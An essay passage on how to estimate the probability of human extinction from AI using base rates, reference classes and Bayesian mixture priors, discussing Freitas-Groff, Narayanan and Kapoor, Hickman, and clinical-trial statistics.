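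AI models now estimate the risk too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question from a survey of AI researchers. The typical answer was about 10%. Giving the models more time to reason hardly changed their estimates but widened their stated uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. The paper suggests that the models were probably echoing published polls, among other things. If so, their 241 similar answers add almost no evidence to the polls, and the same is true of people who repeat a figure they have read.

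Of these differences, the reliance on future capabilities makes a false alarm more likely, while warnings from manufacturers may make it less likely. They are mainly a reason to be less sure of any prior taken from chemicals, rather than to raise or lower it. But it would be a mistake to reject every comparison on the grounds that AI is different. If someone answers each unfavourable precedent by imagining a more powerful system, no evidence could count against their view.

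### Why extinction has no base rate of zero

Only survivors can compile a list of past warnings, so no warning of human extinction on the list will have come true, whether the risk was tiny or large. The fact that none came true is therefore no evidence that the risk is small.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a forum essay, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that because the base rate of human extinction is zero, any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. But no evidence could raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. And an event that has never happened can still be possible. If seven dangerous inventions had each carried a 10% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had a 48% chance of surviving them all.

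Statisticians have a standard way to estimate the rate of something that has not happened in n cases. They start with a broad prior, and one common choice gives

estimated rate = 0.5/(n + 1)

The formula gives about 6% for seven inventions and about 0.6% for 80, so the answer depends heavily on which inventions someone counts as dangerous. It also depends on the prior. A prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely changes the formula to 1/(n + 2), which gives 11% and 1.2%. Neither formula corrects for the fact that only survivors can count the inventions.

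### Freitas-Groff's classes of outcomes

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses several classes of past events to estimate the chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070. The priors range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table shows the figures for a 50-year period.

| Class | What it measures | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
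| Earlier threatening inventions | estimated rate of extinction, given none so far | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | share with a serious defect | near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | chance of an incident that kills everyone | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

Even within one class, the rate depends on which species count as examples. About half of very large animal species died out soon after humans reached their part of the world. If humans are the only relevant example of a more capable species, the rate is 50%. If all eight great ape species count, the average is about 6%, because the other seven caused no known extinctions. If all 450 primate species count, it is 0.1%. Freitas-Groff includes all three rates and gives this class the most weight, partly because arguments about AI already often use the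 comparison with humans and animals.

The choice of average also matters. Freitas-Groff's overall mean is about 4% with an ordinary average and 0.03% with a geometric one, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. If one reference class gives 10% and another 0.001%, the ordinary average is 5% and the geometric average is 0.1%. In a discussion of *Dissolving AI risk*, another forum essay, its author defends the geometric mean of odds as the default for pooling such estimates but accepts that there is a reasonable case for the ordinary average. The ordinary average seems right for reference classes, because someone who thinks the two classes are equally likely to be the correct guide should, by the usual rules of probability, add half of 10% to half of 0.001%.

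Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and it contains at least one error. The geometric mean for current AI systems is 0.14%, which is impossible because the highest figure in that class is 0.10%. Critics of such exercises also complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other with a class that supports its own view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. The high figures here, for example, depend largely on what humans did to other animals.

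These classes of outcomes show how often a certain kind of event ends in disaster, whereas Mazur's class of warnings shows how often people who predicted harm were right. The two rates can be very different. In the example of 1,000 suspected hazards, 10% of the hazards were real but 47% of the warnings were true. A 4% chance of extinction therefore doesn't mean that 96% of AI warnings are false, since someone who warned of a 4% chance would be right.

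To turn the base rate of an outcome into its probability given a warning, a reader has to multiply the prior odds by the warning's likelihood ratio. If informed people are eight times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an unreal one, as in the same example, a prior of 4% rises to 25% and one of 0.03% rises to 0.24%. If they are equally likely to warn in either case, neither prior changes. Mazur's 58% needs no such adjustment, because every case on that list was already a warning.

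### Is any class suitable?

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), argue against all these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a trusted theory or a good track record, and that none of these is available for extinction by AI.

They place events on a spectrum by how well past cases help predict them. Earlier tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political upheavals are harder to predict from past cases, and human extinction from AI is much harder still. They accept that no event has one correct reference class, so the difference is "a matter of degree, not kind". But they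 think animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

A theory can sometimes replace past cases. Astronomers have no past case of human extinction by asteroid, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how rare the large ones are. AI has no comparable theory, so forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, the median forecaster with a strong record gave 0.38%, and few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

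Track records can't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never gives a figure below 1%. This person would give a one-in-a-million disaster a probability 10,000 times too high. The error would affect only the rarest events, so it would barely change the forecaster's overall score. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that someone without this habit was better.

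They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates. This goes too far, because an unknown probability could be high. One reader of the essay objected that its authors could hardly be confident that restrictions were unnecessary. They had already argued that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom, but that principle concerns who must justify a restriction and does not make the danger less likely.

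*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply by Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one. A policymaker who calls a risk "negligible" has made an estimate, but listeners have to guess what it is. Hickman recommends stating a probability and saying in advance what would change it. In one example, a person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid. If the attack happens, they raise the risk to one in a thousand.

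Those figures are inconsistent. An event with a 1% chance can raise the probability of anything else by at most a factor of 100, so the new figure can't exceed one in 10,000. The error supports Hickman's point, since nobody could have found it if the person had said only that the risk was "very low" and then "more worrying".

Critics of reference classes tend to use them too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use a reference class when they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. The dispute is over which class fits, and both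 sides would argue more clearly if they said how much weight they give to the class they choose.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of probability, gives a more exact account of when a past record is a good guide. It proves that a long record of accurate forecasts is unlikely to be luck. If a method is off by 20 percentage points on average across all cases, the chance that it looks accurate to within 5 points in a sample of 200 is at most about 10%. For a sample of 31, the size of Mazur's, that limit rises to about 70%, so the proof offers hardly any assurance. The proof also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, and whether that holds for AI is the point in dispute. For rare decisions with grave consequences, the paper suggests more caution and a range of probabilities instead of a single figure.

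A range of probabilities is often enough for a decision. At the higher of Freitas-Groff's two means, 4%, the cost rule justifies a precaution against extinction if the loss would be more than 24 times the cost. At the lower mean, 0.03%, the loss would have to be more than about 3,300 times the cost. The two means give different answers only for precautions that fall between these thresholds, so people need to settle the choice of class only for those.

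### Mixing the old record with a vague prior

Statisticians who run drug trials have a similar problem, since they may have good data from earlier patients but can't be sure that new patients will resemble them. One solution is a robust mixture prior, which combines a prior based on the old data with a vague one that allows almost anything. According to *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026), a weight of 0.2 on the vague part corresponds to a 20% chance that the old data don't fit the new case.

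The weight changes as results come in. Let w be the weight on the vague part, V the probability it gave to the new results, and H the probability that the historical part gave to them. A formula in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reduces to

new weight on the vague part = wV/(wV + (1 − w)H)

For AI warnings, the historical part of the prior could come from Mazur's 31 cases, and the vague part could treat every false alarm share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Someone who thinks AI warnings are as likely as not to resemble the old ones would set w at 0.5. The table shows what this person should think after reviewers have settled whether each of ten AI warnings was a false alarm.

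| AI warnings judged false | New weight on the vague part | Chance that the next is false | Same, using Mazur's record alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 67% | 23% | 35% |
| 4 of 10 | 29% | 42% | 42% |
| 8 of 10 | 78% | 70% | 51% |

Before any results, the mixture of Mazur's record and a vague prior gives a 46% chance that a warning is false, close to Mazur's 42%. If the new AI cases look like Mazur's, the old record gains weight; otherwise the vague prior dominates and the estimate moves quickly towards the new evidence. With the old record alone, Mazur's 31 cases would outweigh the AI cases until there were about as many of those.

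The vague part of the prior should not be too wide. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) warns that an extremely wide one shifts weight back to the historical data, because it gives little probability to any particular result. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) therefore recommends choosing the weight and the width together. The problem is limited here because a share must lie between 0% and 100%. It would be more serious in a prior for how far a warning overstates the harm, since that factor has no upper limit.

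Collecting ten clear verdicts on AI warnings may take years, but a good enough test of one warning can provide useful evidence much sooner. The trial by Hong and colleagues had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in novices' odds of success at laboratory work, and so a 64% chance of missing it. If chatbots made no difference, the trial had about a 95% chance of finding nothing. Finding nothing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.64, or about 1.5, in favour of no effect, the same as the imagined funding motive. It would raise a reader's probability of no effect from 42% to 52%, or from 12.5% to 18%.

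A trial with 440 people in each group would have a 90% chance of detecting the same effect. If it found nothing, the ratio would be 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, in favour of a false alarm, and the two readers would put the chance of a false alarm at 87% and 58%. If it found the effect, the ratio would be 18 in favour of the warning, and they would put that chance at about 4% and 1%, so their starting reference class would hardly matter. No trial can directly test a warning of extinction, so the starting reference class will matter for much longer in that case, unless those who give the warning name earlier signs that researchers can look for.
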